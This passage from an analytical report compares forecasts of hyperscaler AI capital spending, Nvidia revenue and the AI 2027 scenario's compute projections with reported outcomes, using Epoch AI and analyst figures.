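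Delays had little effect on the total. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) quotes a market analyst who thought some buyers had even brought spending forward to avoid price increases expected later in the year. If so, 2026 spending includes some equipment that companies would otherwise have bought in 2027.

Analysts adjusted their forecasts quickly once they had the companies' plans. By 24 April, the consensus forecast for 2026 spending was $622 billion, according to *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026). That implies growth of 64%, or $683 billion for the four companies.

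### Analysts against a simple trend

The January 2026 error was typical. Consensus estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%, but spending grew by more than 50% each year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Earlier forecasts were further off. In August 2025, Morningstar reported estimates that the four companies would together increase their spending by about $50 billion in 2026, but their October guidance implies an increase of more than $300 billion.

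A simple alternative is to assume that spending will grow by the same percentage as in the previous year. The table compares this rule with the consensus growth rates, applying both to Fitzgerald's totals for the four companies. The growth figure for 2023, a fall of 3%, comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Spending | Analysts' forecast | Error | Simple trend | Error |
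|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | $186 billion | −26% | $150 billion | −40% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $301 billion | −28% | $406 billion | −2% |
| 2026 (October guidance) | $730 billion | $543 billion | −26% | $689 billion | −6% |

Extrapolating the trend works while a boom continues but fails when one starts or stops. It did much better than the analysts' forecasts in 2025 and 2026 but worse in 2024, when spending recovered after a weak year. It would also have been about 25% too high for 2023, because Vanguard's total had grown by 21% in 2022 before falling.

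Analysts repeatedly expected growth in capital spending to slow. According to Goldman Sachs, in December 2025 they expected it to fall from 75% a year to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' spending was still growing at 84%.

Epoch AI published its trend forecast in advance, which makes it a fairer test than a rule chosen afterwards. In February 2026, it projected that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The same trend gives $770 billion for the whole year and about $203 billion for the third quarter. Even without Oracle, the other four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, so spending was probably above the trend, although Fitzgerald and Epoch AI treat leases differently.

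Without the $25 billion to $45 billion of known price increases, the four companies' 2026 total would be $685 billion to $705 billion, and the simple trend would be almost exactly right instead of 6% too low. The trend projects only total dollar spending, so it could not show how much would go toward higher memory prices.

### Companies' own guidance

Companies' guidance for 2025 was well below what they spent, even though they know their own construction plans and orders. The guidance in the next table comes from Fitzgerald.

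| Company | Guidance for 2025 | Spending in 2025 | Spending above guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $105 billion | $132 billion | 26% |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91 billion | 22% |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | 16% (from midpoint) |

By October 2026, the same three companies had raised the midpoints of their guidance by 10% to 12%. They could still miss the new figures, as Amazon did in 2024. In October of that year, Amazon expected to spend $75 billion for the full year, but it spent about $83 billion, excluding finance leases.

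In early 2025, Microsoft wrongly forecast that its capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. The guidance was more believable because Microsoft was also slowing construction and giving up planned leases. It reversed the guidance a quarter later, according to Platformonomics, and spent about $145 billion in fiscal 2026, 81% more than the $80 billion it had planned for fiscal 2025.

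An analyst could reasonably treat annual spending guidance as a low estimate during a boom, but adding a fixed 10% or 20% to it would be risky. The evidence covers only a few years of rapid growth, and the companies did not publish enough about prices in 2025 to show how much of the extra spending bought more equipment.

An accurate spending forecast can also lead to a wrong estimate of computing capacity. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, an analyst who predicted next year's chip spending exactly but used this year's performance per dollar would underestimate the computing capacity by about a third.

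### Nvidia's 2025 revenue

A public estimate from late 2024 put Nvidia's data-center revenue at $173 billion for calendar 2025, based on a forecast of $177 billion for fiscal 2026. Actual data-center revenue that fiscal year was $194 billion, so the forecast was 9% too low, a much smaller error than in the analysts' forecasts of capital spending.

The same estimate was nearly right about revenue but less accurate about the number of chips. Its figure for Nvidia's 2025 production was about 5 million Blackwells. By Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped 3 million by October, excluding China, and at roughly a million a quarter it would have reached about 3.7 million by the end of the year. If the estimate meant finished chips, it was about 35% too high. If it meant dies, which go two to a chip, it amounted to only 2.5 million chips and was about a third too low.

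### The AI 2027 projection

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its supplement on computing, Dean projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

Dean and Epoch AI use nearly the same unit. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which gives the H100 a score of about 15,800, or eight times its 8-bit speed in trillions of operations per second. Dividing another chip's score by the H100's gives about the same number of H100-equivalents (H100e) as Epoch AI's method. Dean leaves out chips that score below 4,000, such as the H20 and Google's older TPU v5e. Epoch AI includes them, but they make up a few percent of its total.

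More importantly, Dean projects the computing capacity *available* worldwide, while Epoch AI counts chips *delivered*. The next table therefore includes both delivered and running chips, with chips assumed to start running one quarter after delivery. Its figures for 2026 and 2027 are based on the assumption that Epoch AI's totals grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly chip sales.

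| End of year | Dean (H100e) | Epoch AI, delivered | Epoch AI, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million | 100 million |

Dean's projection for 2025 was 10% below the number of chips delivered and about 12% above the number running. At the current growth rate, the number running would reach 100 million H100 equivalents almost exactly when Dean expected. If chips start running two quarters after delivery, however, only 12 million were running at the end of 2025, and the same growth would give 75 million by the end of 2027.

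The match for 2025 is partly luck. Dean estimated that the world had 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, whereas Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.6 million. The two nearly agree on Nvidia's 2023 sales, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from chips made before 2023, which Dean puts at 2 million H100e and Epoch AI at less than 0.3 million. Epoch AI's total is too low because its data begin in 2022 and leave out some makers, but these omissions are unlikely to explain the whole gap because older chips were slow.

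From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's total grew about 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold in Dean's figures. Dean's starting figure was too high and the assumed growth too slow, and by 2025 the two errors had largely cancelled out. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of 21.3 million H100e for the end of 2025.

Growth has since slowed towards Dean's rate, to 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in quarterly sales has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived. If growth fell to twofold a year from the end of 2025, the number of chips delivered would reach only 80 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

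*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, found that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, while progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The largest training run may have been an exception to the pace of compute growth. The reviewers doubted that any company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, but they were very uncertain.

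### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts for individual companies have sometimes been far too high. Dean projected that xAI would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, because Musk had announced around $30 billion of server spending. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned only about 550,000 in total at the end of the year. Even if xAI made all of the unnamed company's purchases from Nvidia, the resulting figure of about 890,000 H100e would be well below Dean's projection.

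Intel missed a much smaller target of more than $500 million in 2024 revenue from its Gaudi AI chips. On the company's earnings call that October, chief executive Pat Gelsinger said Intel would miss it because customers had adopted Gaudi more slowly than expected. He blamed the change from one version to the next and software that was hard to use. Because the shortfall came from weak demand, an analyst who looked only at how many chips Intel could make would not have predicted it.

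The target was about a tenth of AMD's AI chip revenue that year and less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so missing it hardly affected the world total. But a list of forecasts for Nvidia and the hyperscalers alone would leave out the companies whose products failed to sell, and make it seem that companies always exceed their plans.

Late data centers have also had a small effect on annual totals. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by 3% because of delayed capacity. The effect could be much larger for a developer waiting for that capacity, since it might have to postpone a training run for months.

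### The next test

The consensus forecast is again that growth will slow. Vanguard's figures show spending rising roughly 40%, from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then staying almost flat until 2030. If the four companies instead repeated the growth in their 2026 guidance, they would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027.

Analysts have already raised their 2027 spending forecasts sharply. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. The original figure was less than Alphabet spent in 2025. Goldman Sachs thinks the 2027 consensus is probably still too low.

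Alphabet's commitments also point to more growth. According to Fitzgerald, the company had promised $924 billion of future purchases as of the end of September 2026, although these cover several years and include more than chips.

However, the four companies have less spare cash to support another year of such growth. In the 12 months to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter. Further growth at the same rate would therefore depend more on borrowing or much higher revenue, and past spending trends cannot predict either.
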